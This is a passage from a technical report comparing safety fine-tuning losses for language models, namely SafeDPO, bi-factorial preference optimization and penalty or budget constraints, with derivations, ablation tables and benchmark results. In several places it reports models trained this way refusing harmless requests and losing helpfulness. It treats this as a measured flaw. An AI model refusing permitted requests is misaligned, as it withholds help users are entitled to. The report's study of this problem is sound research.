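| 30 | 0.047 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| 150 | 0.0000003 | 0.0067 | 1.000 |

The margin doubles the weight of a mixed pair at the first step and has a larger effect later in training. Without a margin, a pair loses nine-tenths of its initial weight by the time the gap reaches 30 nats. With Δ = 10, a mixed pair at that gap still has almost its full weight, about 21 times that of a pair of safe responses with the same gap. Its weight falls to one half only at 100 nats, when the model has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 10⁴³.

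Small changes per token can produce a gap that large, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If both responses have 100 tokens, the model can reach a gap of 100 nats by raising the log-probability of each token in the safe response by half a nat and lowering that of each token in the unsafe one by the same amount. With 1,000 tokens each, a twentieth of a nat per token is enough. The same Δ is therefore a weaker requirement on long responses than on short ones.

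The two responses can't always contribute equally to the gap, though. A log-probability can't go above zero, so a refusal that starts at −60 can rise by at most 60 nats, and the other 40 have to come from making the unsafe response less likely. In practice, the drop in the unsafe response's probability may account for nearly all of the gap, and the safe response can even lose probability, a problem called likelihood displacement.

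The half-weight point is at Δ/β nats, so β and Δ need tuning together. If a team halves β to 0.05 and leaves Δ at 10, mixed pairs keep most of their weight up to nearly 200 nats. Keeping the point at 100 nats requires halving Δ as well.

Kim and colleagues argue in their preprint that the margin doesn't change which model is best. Their reasoning is roughly that the unsafe response already has an infinitely lower reward, and adding Δ to an infinite gap leaves it infinite. Real training stops long before any gap is infinite, so the margin can still make a large difference to the trained model.

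Nguyen and colleagues derive the same term from C, their fixed penalty on unsafe responses. When the winner is safe and the loser is unsafe, their loss is −log σ(u − C), which is SafeDPO's loss with Δ = C. If instead the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, the loss is −log σ(u + C).

Their derivation also explains the swap. Once C exceeds the difference in helpfulness, the safe response has the higher reward and should be preferred. A very large C would enforce this everywhere, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it makes training numerically unstable. Swapping and dropping pairs has much the same effect without putting such a large value in the loss.

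After the swap, the safe response is always the preferred one when paired with an unsafe response. Widening the gap between them therefore always lowers the loss, and Δ controls only how long the pressure to widen it stays strong. Without the swap, Δ would act as a fixed penalty on harm. Annotators sometimes preferred the unsafe response, and those choices would hold the gap near (C + difference in helpfulness reward)/β, or a little over 100 nats for C = 10 and β = 0.1.

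### Reference settings

Kim and colleagues used these settings for their main results:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| β | 0.1 |
| Safety margin Δ | 10 |
| Learning rate | 1e-6, cosine schedule, 3% warm-up |
| Epochs | 3 |
| Batch size | 8 pairs per GPU, no gradient accumulation |
| Maximum length | 512 tokens |
| Weight decay | 0.05 |
| Precision | bfloat16 |

The SafeDPO runs used a machine with 16 A100 GPUs. If all 16 trained in parallel, each step covered 128 pairs, and three passes over 27,000 pairs took at most about 630 steps. The number was lower if the runs dropped pairs in which both responses were unsafe.

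The reference model is also part of the training setup. It was first fine-tuned on the same dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, for three epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5, ten times the rate Kim and colleagues used afterwards. A team that starts from a public chat model shouldn't expect the same results.

SafeDPO can give worse results with other training setups. *Suan* used it to train models from eight families for one epoch at a learning rate of 2e-4, with low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The resulting models resisted harmful prompts well, but they refused many harmless ones and wrote poorer answers. The learning rate was 200 times the reference value, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because adapters normally need a higher rate. But these runs are weak evidence of how SafeDPO behaves at its reference settings.

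### Which part does the work

SafeDPO modifies plain DPO by reordering some pairs, dropping others and adding a margin. The ablations mostly separate these effects, although each result appears to come from a single training run.

In the first ablation, Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO with the margin Δ set to 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the harmless ratio stayed high throughout. They describe SafeDPO without a margin as comparable to Safe RLHF in both safety and helpfulness, and Safe RLHF had a harmless ratio of 89% on the same test. With Δ = 10, SafeDPO reached about 97%, compared with 45% for the reference model. Reordering the data therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the margin for the last several points.

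Helpfulness got worse at Δ = 50. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the nearly constant weight in the last column of the earlier table, which makes training resemble unweighted DPO, which can make a model degenerate. They recommend a margin between 0 and 10.

In the table, Δ = 10 and Δ = 50 give mixed pairs almost the same weight up to a gap of about 70 nats, so the two runs should be nearly identical until then. If the larger margin is what reduced helpfulness, many pairs must have gone well past 70 nats. A team can check whether its own run is reaching that range by logging the average gap on mixed pairs.

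In the second ablation, Kim and colleagues added the margin term to plain DPO, using three versions of the data. One version, DPO-SafeBetter, uses the filter from the earlier sections, which removes only pairs with an unsafe winner. The first four numeric columns show the harmless ratio.

| Method | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 | Helpfulness, Δ = 0 | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
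| DPO, more helpful response wins | 38.6% | 43.75% | 49.5% | 51.63% | 10.00 | 9.18 |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 50.5% | 56% | 60.5% | 62.13% | 9.04 | 8.82 |
| DPO, less harmful response wins | 76.82% | 86.25% | 90.13% | 93.88% | 1.04 | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | – | – | – | 97.24% | – | 4.86 |

These figures differ by about a point from those for the same methods in the first section's table, where DPO on helpfulness scored 37.59%. SafeDPO has two published scores, 96.87% and 97.24%. One breakdown of the results covers 798 test prompts, in which case the two scores would differ by three responses. With that many prompts, the margin of error is about 3.5 points for scores near 50% and about 1 point for scores near 97%.

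The margin does little for DPO trained on helpfulness. When the winner is unsafe and the loser safe, h_l − h_w is −1, so the loss becomes −log σ(u + 10) and the pair starts with a weight of 0.00005. The margin therefore removes nearly all the effect of pairs that teach the model to prefer harmful answers, but it doesn't reverse them, so they don't teach the model to prefer safe ones.

With those pairs switched off, the model in the first row at Δ = 10 effectively trains on almost the same data as DPO-SafeBetter. The main difference is that its data still includes pairs with two unsafe responses, which DPO-SafeBetter removes because their winners are unsafe. These unsafe pairs are the most likely reason its harmless ratio is lower, at 51.63% against 62.13% for DPO-SafeBetter. This is indirect evidence for dropping them.

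Comparing DPO-SafeBetter with SafeDPO at Δ = 10 is more informative because, under the published rule, both train on every pair with a safe winner and use the same margin. SafeDPO only adds the swapped pairs. With them, the harmless ratio rises from 62% to 97%, and helpfulness falls from 8.82 to 4.86. If the reported SafeDPO runs followed the preprint's rule instead, they also included pairs with two unsafe responses. Those pairs probably lower safety, so the effect of the swap would be larger.

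The swapped pairs may matter so much because their more helpful response is the unsafe one, so the model has to learn some difference other than helpfulness to rank them correctly. When the safe response is also the more helpful one, the model can rank the pair correctly by learning only what makes an answer helpful. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a dataset with few swapped pairs will give much weaker results than PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, however large it is.

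The margin helps a lot when the pairs are already in the right order, but it can't make up for a wrong order. In the third row, where the less harmful response wins, the mixed pairs should already be in the right order, and the margin adds 17 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the margin brings only modest gains when added to other methods, which is fair for the first two rows but understates the third.

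It also tripled that model's helpfulness score, which is harder to explain. The margin shifts weight towards mixed pairs, where the safe response in this dataset is often also the more helpful one, and away from pairs of safe responses, which this version ranks by harmlessness alone. The model was still less helpful than SafeDPO, which ranks two safe responses by helpfulness.

DPO trained on helpfulness gave unsafe responses to 498 of the 798 prompts. SafeDPO gave safe responses to 473 of those, and to all the prompts that the DPO model had answered safely. Compared with DPO-SafeBetter, SafeDPO was safer on 377 prompts and less safe on one.

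### Model size

Kim and colleagues repeated the training on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with the same settings each time.

| Starting model | Parameters | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 96.38% | 4.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 95.50% | 4.43 |
| Alpaca (Llama 2) | 7 billion | 97.24% | 4.86 |
| Alpaca (Llama 3) | 8 billion | 97.88% | 4.29 |
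| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 97.00% | 7.60 |

The harmless ratio hardly changes with model size, and the same β and Δ worked for three generations of models, which helps anyone who can't run a large search over settings. These results are weaker evidence that the method scales, because every model was first fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, then trained with SafeDPO on the same data and tested on prompts from that dataset.

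Most of the differences in helpfulness are too small to interpret. When Kim and colleagues repeated the 7-billion-parameter run with three random seeds, helpfulness averaged 4.38 with a standard error of 0.11, while other tables in the paper give 4.61 and 4.86 for this model. The jump to 7.60 at 13 billion parameters is too large to be that kind of noise. Model size could explain it, but the jump comes from one model, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored lowest of all.

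### Other pairwise losses

The keep, swap and drop rule doesn't depend on the DPO loss, and Nguyen and colleagues apply it to their whole family of losses. In SafeDPO, the σ part of a mixed pair's weight cannot exceed 1. They see this as a weakness and prefer a loss whose weight keeps growing as the model gets further from the required margin.

On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, they tried penalties from 5 to 50. Small penalties barely improved safety, 30 gave the best balance, and safety fell at 40 and above. At 30, their model was slightly safer than one trained with SafeDPO.

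Their best penalty value is unsuitable for SafeDPO, where the recommended maximum is 10, because the penalty acts very differently in the two losses. By their formula, at their best settings, a mixed pair starts with a weight of about 10¹⁵, while a pair of safe responses starts at 0.5. They cap the size of each update, which presumably keeps training stable, but in any batch with a mixed pair, the pairs of safe responses can still have almost no influence at first. SafeDPO avoids this because its weights can't exceed 1.

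Kim and colleagues also propose an extension called SafeDAA, which applies the same rewriting rule and margin to any loss of the form g(u), where g is convex. They write that SafeDPO's guarantees carry over, but leave experiments to future work.

That claim can't be right for at least one of the intended losses, IPO's squared loss, which the preprint writes as g(u) = (u − 1)². With the margin, the loss on a mixed pair becomes (u − Δ − 1)², which is lowest at u = 1 + Δ. At β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, that is a gap of 110 nats. The best model therefore gives unsafe responses a small but nonzero probability, and the gap depends on Δ.

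For a practitioner, that may be an advantage. With a squared loss, training stops pushing the unsafe response down once the pair reaches its target gap. Bi-factorial preference optimization uses a squared loss, with a different target gap for each combination of safety labels.

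## Bi-factorial preference optimization: fitting targets that depend on the safety labels

Bi-factorial preference optimization keeps every pair in its original order, with the helpfulness winner first, and uses the safety labels to set a target for the log-ratio gap. The loss is the squared difference between the gap and that target.

### From one target to four

The squared loss comes from IPO (identity preference optimization), which gives every pair the same target:

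$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(g_\theta(x,y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

With τ = 0.01, the target is 50 nats. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) motivates the squared term by explaining that it discourages large departures from the reference model, whereas DPO can push a model towards always giving the same answer. However, according to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), a uniform target strengthens training on pairs whose responses are almost equally good and weakens it on pairs where one response is much better.

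Zhang and colleagues keep the squared loss but let the target depend on the two safety labels. In this report's notation, where 1 − h is 1 for a safe response, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(g_\theta(x,y_w,y_l) - \frac{t}{\tau}\right)^2\right], \qquad t = \tfrac{3}{2}(1-h_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h_l) - \alpha$$

The constant α shifts all the targets together, and their main experiments use α = 0.5.

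| Kind of pair (h_w, h_l) | t for any α | t at α = 0.5 | t at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe winner, unsafe loser (0, 1) | 1.5 − α | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both safe (0, 0) | 1 − α | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both unsafe (1, 1) | −α | −0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe winner, safe loser (1, 0) | −0.5 − α | −1 | −0.5 |

At α = 0.5, the targets encode a ranking of four kinds of response, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with replies to a question about heroin. The best reply advises against taking it and suggests professional help for addiction. A bare warning not to take it ranks second, a one-line statement that injecting is the most common method ranks third, and a detailed account of how to buy the drug ranks last. The less helpful of two harmful responses ranks higher because it gives the user less information to act on.

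SafeDPO discards pairs in which both responses are harmful. When training includes such a pair and it is the only one for its prompt, nothing in the loss makes both responses unlikely, because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

### Training with the loss

The code is even shorter than SafeDPO's, because no pair needs swapping or dropping:

```python
def bifactorial_loss(logp_w, logp_l, ref_w, ref_l, h_w, h_l,
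                     tau=0.01, alpha=0.5):
    gap = (logp_w - ref_w) - (logp_l - ref_l)
    target = (1.5 * (1 - h_w) - 0.5 * (1 - h_l) - alpha) / tau
    return ((gap - target) ** 2).mean()
```

Each pair's pull on the model is proportional to its gap's distance from the target, and it reverses if the gap passes the target. At τ = 0.01, a mixed pair starts 100 nats away and a pair with matching labels starts 50 nats away, so the mixed pair pulls twice as hard. The ratio is the same at SafeDPO's first step. Once both gaps have moved 50 nats toward their targets, the pair with matching labels stops pulling, while the mixed pair still pulls at half its initial strength.

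At their published settings, the two methods push mixed pairs toward similar gaps. SafeDPO's mixed pairs lose half their weight at Δ/β = 100 nats, which is also the bi-factorial target for mixed pairs. The methods differ more in how they handle a wrong label. Suppose a pair has a gap of +100 nats, but a labeling error sets its target at −100. The pair is then 200 nats from its target, and its weight is twice that of any correctly labeled mixed pair at the start of training. In DPO, the weight on a pair can't exceed β, however badly the model ranks it.

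The target is also relative to the reference model, so reaching it doesn't guarantee that the trained model ranks the pair correctly. If the reference model favors an unsafe response by 120 nats, reaching a target of 100 nats still leaves that response ahead by 20. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the equivalent result for IPO, that a model with zero loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model favors the wrong response by more than the target.

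The paper is inconsistent about the sign of α. Its main text describes α as useful "when set to negative values", but the loss subtracts α, the experiments use +0.5, and the appendix requires a value between 0 and 1. The positive sign produces the ranking above. With α = −0.5 in this formula, the target for two unsafe responses would be +0.5, which favors the more thorough harmful answer, and the target for an unsafe winner and a safe loser would be zero.

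Anyone using the published code should therefore print the targets for all four kinds of pair before training. Checking the initial loss is not enough. With the correct settings, it is 2,500 for pairs with matching labels and 10,000 for mixed pairs, but inverting the safety labels gives the same values because it changes only the signs of the targets, not their squares.

### The reward behind the targets

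DPO starts from a reward and derives a loss. Here we can go the other way and ask what reward the four targets imply.

Suppose we average the squared loss over all pairs of responses to one prompt. Reversing the order of a pair changes the sign of both its gap and its target, so the loss stays the same. The best fit then gives each response a log-ratio equal to its average target against the other responses, divided by τ, plus a constant. DPO's exact solution has the same form, with the reward in place of the average target and the penalty strength in place of τ.

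To calculate it, let p_safe be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, let p_help be the chance that the response is more helpful than a randomly chosen one, and let E_s be the average safety of responses to the prompt. When the response wins on helpfulness, its average target is (3/2)p_safe − (1/2)E_s − α. When it loses, its average target is (1/2)p_safe − (3/2)E_s + α. Weighting these by p_help and 1 − p_help gives

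$$r(x,y) = \big(p_{\mathrm{safe}} + A_1\big)\big(p_{\mathrm{help}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \text{constant}, \qquad A_1 = E_s - 2\alpha$$

Zhang and colleagues state this reward for α = 0, where A₁ is E_s, and the value for other α follows from the general relation in their appendix. Their theorem also assumes that the pairs come from the model in training, which is not true of a fixed dataset. The derivation further assumes that a response's chance of winning on helpfulness doesn't depend on whether its opponent is safe. The lack of correlation between helpfulness and safety in BeaverTails suggests that this assumption roughly holds for similar data.

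At α = 0.5, A₁ is E_s − 1, and the reward splits into two cases:

$$r = \begin{cases} E_s\,\big(p_{\mathrm{help}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big) & \text{safe response} \\[2pt] -(1-E_s)\,\big(p_{\mathrm{help}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big) & \text{unsafe response} \end{cases}$$

Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe response and lowers that of an unsafe one. If 70% of the responses to a prompt are safe, the reward runs from 0.35 for the least helpful safe response to 1.05 for the most helpful, and from −0.15 for the least helpful unsafe response to −0.45 for the most helpful. This is because, in the table of targets at α = 0.5, a pair with one safe and one unsafe response favors the safe one by the same amount whichever is more helpful, so helpfulness matters only between two safe responses or two unsafe ones.

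Other values of α can break this pattern. At α = 0, helpfulness counts in favor of unsafe responses too. With 70% of responses safe, the most helpful unsafe response would score 1.05 and the least helpful safe one 0.85, so training would favor a thorough harmful answer over a curt refusal. At α = 0.9, with half of the responses safe, helpfulness counts against safe responses. Only α = 0.5 rewards helpfulness in safe responses and penalizes it in unsafe ones for every mixture of the two.

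### Four responses by hand

Zhang and colleagues test the loss on a toy problem with four possible responses and no prompt. The helpfulness order is y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄, and only y₁ and y₃ are safe. If the reference model gives each response a probability of 25% and all six pairs count equally, the exact solution sets each response's log-ratio to the sum of its targets against the other three, divided by 4τ, where 4 is the number of responses.

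| Response | Sum of targets | Log-ratio, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ (safe) | 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 | +0.625 | 41% | almost 100% |
| y₂ (unsafe) | −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5 | −0.625 | 12% | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| y₃ (safe) | −0.5 + 1 + 1 = 1.5 | +0.375 | 32% | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| y₄ (unsafe) | −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | −0.375 | 15% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The order is y₁, y₃, y₄, y₂, as intended. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation (τ = 1, 1,800 training steps, five repeats), the bi-factorial loss recovered this order, while DPO and IPO ranked the responses by helpfulness alone.

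The right order doesn't make the model safe. At τ = 1, the best possible model still gives an unsafe response 27% of the time. That is lower than the reference model's 50% and the 44% from IPO's solution, computed the same way, but still too high for deployment. At τ = 0.01, the value used to train real models, the unsafe share is negligible. The share of y₃ is also negligible, even though y₃ is safe, because y₁ gets nearly all the probability.

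The example also shows that the loss can't always reach zero. The targets put y₁ above y₃ by 0.5 and y₃ above y₄ by 1, which would put y₁ above y₄ by 1.5, but the target for that pair is 1. At τ = 0.01, the average loss starts at 7,500 and can't fall below about 417. If many prompts have more than two responses, a training loss that levels off in the hundreds doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed.

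### Training a base model

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has had no instruction training. They first fine-tuned it on example responses from UltraChat, a general conversation dataset, and from PKU-SafeRLHF to produce the reference model. They then trained on the mix of UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs described in section two, with τ = 0.01 and α = 0.5. Each stage took about six hours on four A100 GPUs.

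Zhang and colleagues balanced each step between the two datasets. To limit the loss of general knowledge, they trained only the second layer of the feed-forward part of each transformer block. They trained the same layers in their own baseline runs.

Those baselines include the first section's DPO run on mixed data and an IPO run on the same pairs. The multi-objective baseline uses reinforcement learning, with the public reward model ArmoRM scoring both helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its share of harmless responses, averaged over four prompt sets. These include AdvBench, which contains direct harmful requests, and the adversarial part of ALERT, which contains disguised ones.

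| Training of Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Harmless, average | Harmless, AdvBench | Harmless, ALERT adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91% | 100% | 99.98% |
| DPO | 14.71 | 39.71% | 4.23% | 33.46% |
| IPO | 13.15 | 89.76% | 88.65% | 88.00% |
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | 10.83 | 64.88% | 21.15% | 69.16% |
| Bi-factorial | 13.33 | 95.24% | 98.65% | 96.42% |

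The bi-factorial model was nearly as safe as the one trained on safety data alone, and its win rate was three times as high. It was also much safer than a model trained with DPO on the same data, but most of that improvement came from IPO. Replacing DPO's loss with IPO's raised the average share of harmless responses by 50 points, without changing how the method uses the safety labels. The bi-factorial targets and the balanced batches together added another five or six points. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, they cut the number of harmful responses from 59 to 7.

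The paper's headline harmlessness score is less informative. It averages these results with twelve tests in which the model mostly picks or classifies answers about bias, ethics and toxicity. All the models in the table score between 56% and 60% on those tests. One of the twelve, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence, so a higher score is worse, but the average treats it as better.

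### Adding safety to a finished chat model

The second experiment applies the losses to Zephyr-7b-beta, using the set of about 1,500 prompts from section two. The set contains no general helpfulness data, so balanced batches can't explain any of the differences.

| Training of Zephyr-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Harmless, average | Harmless, AdvBench | Harmless, ALERT | Harmless, ALERT adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
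| None | 10.99 | 62.94% | 20.19% | 79.08% | 66.68% |
| DPO | 13.07 | 74.39% | 44.00% | 89.22% | 76.33% |
| IPO | 13.74 | 72.82% | 41.35% | 87.48% | 74.55% |
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | 12.56 | 65.02% | 21.15% | 82.13% | 69.16% |
| Bi-factorial | 14.41 | 88.79% | 86.54% | 86.34% | 94.47% |

These AlpacaEval scores come from Zhang and colleagues' full results; their summary table gives 13.07 for DPO, IPO and reinforcement learning alike.

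This result is better evidence for the label-dependent targets than the Mistral experiment, because the bi-factorial model beats IPO by 16 points. The advantage comes from AdvBench and the adversarial prompts. DPO and IPO do slightly better on ordinary ALERT prompts.

The targets differ from IPO's in size as well as sign, though. IPO's target is 50 nats for every pair, while the bi-factorial target for a mixed pair is 100. In a run of only ten minutes, the larger target may simply have moved the model further. An IPO run with τ = 0.005, which doubles its target, would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one.

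Reinforcement learning barely improved safety in either experiment. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the public reward model gave good and bad responses scores too similar to learn from. That makes these runs a weak stand-in for training with a reward or cost model built for the task. The results also look doubtful because the two reinforcement-learning models have identical scores, to two decimal places, on AdvBench and both parts of ALERT, despite different starting points and training data.

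### What the ablations can separate

Zhang and colleagues repeated the Mistral training with different values of α and, in one run, with ordinary random batches instead of balanced ones.

| Mistral-7B run | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Harmless, average |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, random batches | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| Bi-factorial, α = 0, random batches | 15.59 | 88.76% |
| Bi-factorial, α = 0 | 12.76 | 92.87% |
| Bi-factorial, α = 0.1 | 13.61 | 87.39% |
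| Bi-factorial, α = 0.3 | 14.06 | 91.73% |
| Bi-factorial, α = 0.5 | 13.33 | 95.24% |
| Bi-factorial, α = 0.7 | 9.01 | 96.28% |
| Bi-factorial, α = 0.9 | 7.21 | 96.66% |

With α = 0 and random batches, the bi-factorial model was no safer than IPO, although it was more helpful. Balanced batches then added four points of safety, and raising α to 0.5 added two more. Both gains may be due to variation between runs. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 moves every target by only 10 nats, in the direction that should improve safety, yet the share of harmless responses fell by more than five points. The most likely explanation is that two runs with nearly identical settings can differ by several points.

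The effect of balanced batches is also doubtful because the two datasets were the same size, so a random batch would already contain about half of each. Balancing removes only the chance variation around that half. It could matter much more for a team with 100,000 helpfulness pairs and 2,000 safety pairs. Most people would want balancing for that kind of case, but this ablation doesn't test it.

The fall in helpfulness above α = 0.5 is large enough to trust. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the shrinking difference between more and less helpful safe responses. The target for two safe responses falls from 50 nats at α = 0.5 to 10 at α = 0.9, and every pair in the general helpfulness data has that target. Raising α above 0.5 improves safety by less than two points, so there is little reason to do it.

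They also varied the target for mixed pairs while holding the others at ±0.5:

| Target t for mixed pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Harmless, average |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.75 | 13.15 | 94.25% |
| ±1 (default) | 13.33 | 95.24% |
| ±1.5 | 11.36 | 95.12% |
| ±2.5 | 9.00 | 95.47% |

A larger target for mixed pairs reduced helpfulness and left safety about the same. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they raised SafeDPO's margin to 50. Raising a mixed pair's target beyond about 100 nats seems to reduce helpfulness without improving safety.

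Changing τ had a bigger effect than any of this. At τ = 0.1, the share of harmless responses fell from 95.24% to 81.45% and the AlpacaEval score from 13.33 to 6.4. At τ = 1, the harmless share fell to 77.52%, and on AdvBench to 48.08%. Zhang and colleagues say τ mainly affects training and convergence, and warn that changing it may require a different learning rate or number of steps. But the four-response example shows that τ also determines how much probability the best model leaves on unsafe responses, even with perfect convergence. Raising τ to keep a model closer to the reference is therefore likely to make it less safe.

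The choice of trainable layers also affects the results. When low-rank adapters replaced the selected layers, the bi-factorial model was about as safe, with 94.73% harmlessness, but its AlpacaEval score dropped to 7.77. IPO's AlpacaEval score fell similarly, to 6.14, and its harmlessness rose to 93.97%, within a point of the bi-factorial model's. Zhang and colleagues say they had too little time to tune the adapters. The published settings don't transfer to adapters, so anyone using them will need time for tuning.

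### Results on newer models

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained two newer chat models with the bi-factorial loss as a baseline for their own method. They used the official training scripts and averaged results over three runs. The three safety tests in the table measure the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response, so lower is better. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

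| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | ALERT | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | 7.50% | 34.15% | 3.81% | 75.44% |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.67% | 14.83% | 3.26% | 62.55% |
| Bi-factorial | 4.16% | 29.73% | 7.22% | 78.32% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 13.83% | 41.88% | 8.62% | 81.65% |
| DPO on safety labels | 18.33% | 40.91% | 9.61% | 80.67% |
| Bi-factorial | 11.33% | 34.31% | 5.83% | 83.85% |

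The gains in safety are much smaller than on Mistral or Zephyr, partly because these models were already fairly safe. On Llama, harmful responses to ALERT prompts nearly doubled. The bi-factorial loss preserved general ability very well. Llama lost 13 points in mathematics after DPO on the safety labels, but gained three with the bi-factorial loss. However, the bi-factorial training data included general helpfulness pairs and the data for that DPO run did not, so the loss may account for only part of the difference.

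The method Niu and colleagues propose was considerably safer. Llama gave harmful responses to 0.18% of HarmBench prompts and Qwen to 0.50%, and the models kept most of their mathematical ability. The method restricts updates to directions that have little effect on general tasks. It uses reinforcement learning with a safety classifier as the reward, so it needs new responses throughout training, which the offline methods avoid.

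Neither group tested how often the bi-factorial models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model can score well on general benchmarks and still refuse such requests, as the Llama model that Chua and colleagues trained on mixed pairs did.

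## What constraint the losses enforce

SafeDPO, bi-factorial preference optimization and Bregman Safety Optimization each prove that their loss leads to a particular ideal model. SafeDPO's ideal model never gives an unsafe response. Bregman Safety Optimization's ideal model gives unsafe responses less often, and the bi-factorial one trades safety against helpfulness within a fixed range. A trained model can be far from its ideal, because the proofs assume more data and training than anyone has.

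### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a refusal, a safe answer and a harmful answer. The reference model gives them probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and their helpfulness rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, DPO's exact solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward), which gives weights of 0.2, 0.815 and 3.695. These sum to 4.710, so the harmful answer's probability is 3.695/4.710, or 78%.

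The hard constraint sets the harmful answer's weight to zero, while a finite penalty of C = 5 divides it by e⁵ ≈ 148 and leaves the answer a 2.4% share. To meet a 10% budget, the harmful answer's weight must be one-ninth of the other two combined. A penalty of log 33 ≈ 3.5 would achieve this by dividing the weight by about 33.

| Constraint | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
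| None | 4.2% | 17.3% | 78.4% |
| 10% budget (multiplier 3.5) | 17.7% | 72.3% | 10.0% |
| Finite penalty, C = 5 | 19.2% | 78.4% | 2.4% |
| Hard constraint | 19.7% | 80.3% | 0% |

The safe answer is about four times as likely as the refusal in every row. None of these constraints favors refusing over answering safely, and they would change nothing on a prompt with no unsafe responses. SafeDPO refuses some harmless requests, which Kim and colleagues call consistent with its hard constraint, but the constraint doesn't require those refusals. They must come from how the model generalizes from dangerous prompts to harmless ones that resemble them.

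With a smaller β, the harmful answer's probability drops from near 1 to near 0 over a narrower range of penalties. The drop occurs around the point where the penalty equals the harmful answer's reward advantage over the best safe answer, which is 1 here. With β = 0.1, the harmful answer's probability is 62.5% at a penalty of 1, 1.1% at 1.5, and about 10⁻¹⁷ at 5.

### Budgets and penalties

With a yes/no cost, the expected-cost constraint says that the average of h must stay under a budget b. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

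$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] - b\big)$$

For a fixed λ, the term λb is constant, and dropping it leaves the finite-penalty objective with C = λ. Every budget above zero therefore corresponds to some penalty, and every penalty corresponds to a budget equal to the unsafe share that remains under it. Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier throughout training. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues instead find the best multiplier first, then run a single ordinary alignment with it.

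This equivalence depends on the cost being yes/no. If the cost measured severity, the multiplier would penalize a very harmful response more than a mildly harmful one, and no single value of C could reproduce that difference.

A model can also meet a budget on average while far exceeding it on some prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten is like the example and the other nine never draw a harmful response. The unconstrained model is harmful 7.8% of the time on average, which already meets a 10% budget. The multiplier is then zero, and the model keeps giving the harmful answer to the dangerous prompt 78% of the time. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* uses the name "safety compensation" for constraints that hold only on average. Yes/no labels rule out one form of it, because a very safe response can't score below zero and cancel a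 harmful one, but harmless prompts can still offset dangerous ones in the average.

The budget on this mix of prompts would have to be 1% to bring the rate on the dangerous prompt down to 10%. A team using a budget should therefore compute it over dangerous prompts only, and look at the worst prompts as well as the average.

A fixed penalty doesn't depend on the mix of prompts, but it also doesn't cap the harmful share on each prompt. If the harmful answer had a reward of 6 instead of 2, its share would be 57% with a penalty of C = 5.

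### How large the penalty must be

Kim and colleagues prove a bound that does hold for every prompt. The ideal model's unsafe share is at most ε if

$$C \;\ge\; (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Here δ is the smallest total probability that the reference model gives to safe responses on any prompt. The first term covers the worst case, in which every unsafe response has the highest possible reward and every safe one the lowest. The second term grows as safe responses become rarer, and the third grows as the target gets stricter.

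In the example, the rewards span 2, δ is 0.5 and β is 1, so the penalty needed for an unsafe share of 1% is at most 2 + 0 + 4.6 = 6.6. The exact penalty is 5.9. The bound is higher because it is calculated as if the safe answer's reward were 0, like the refusal's.

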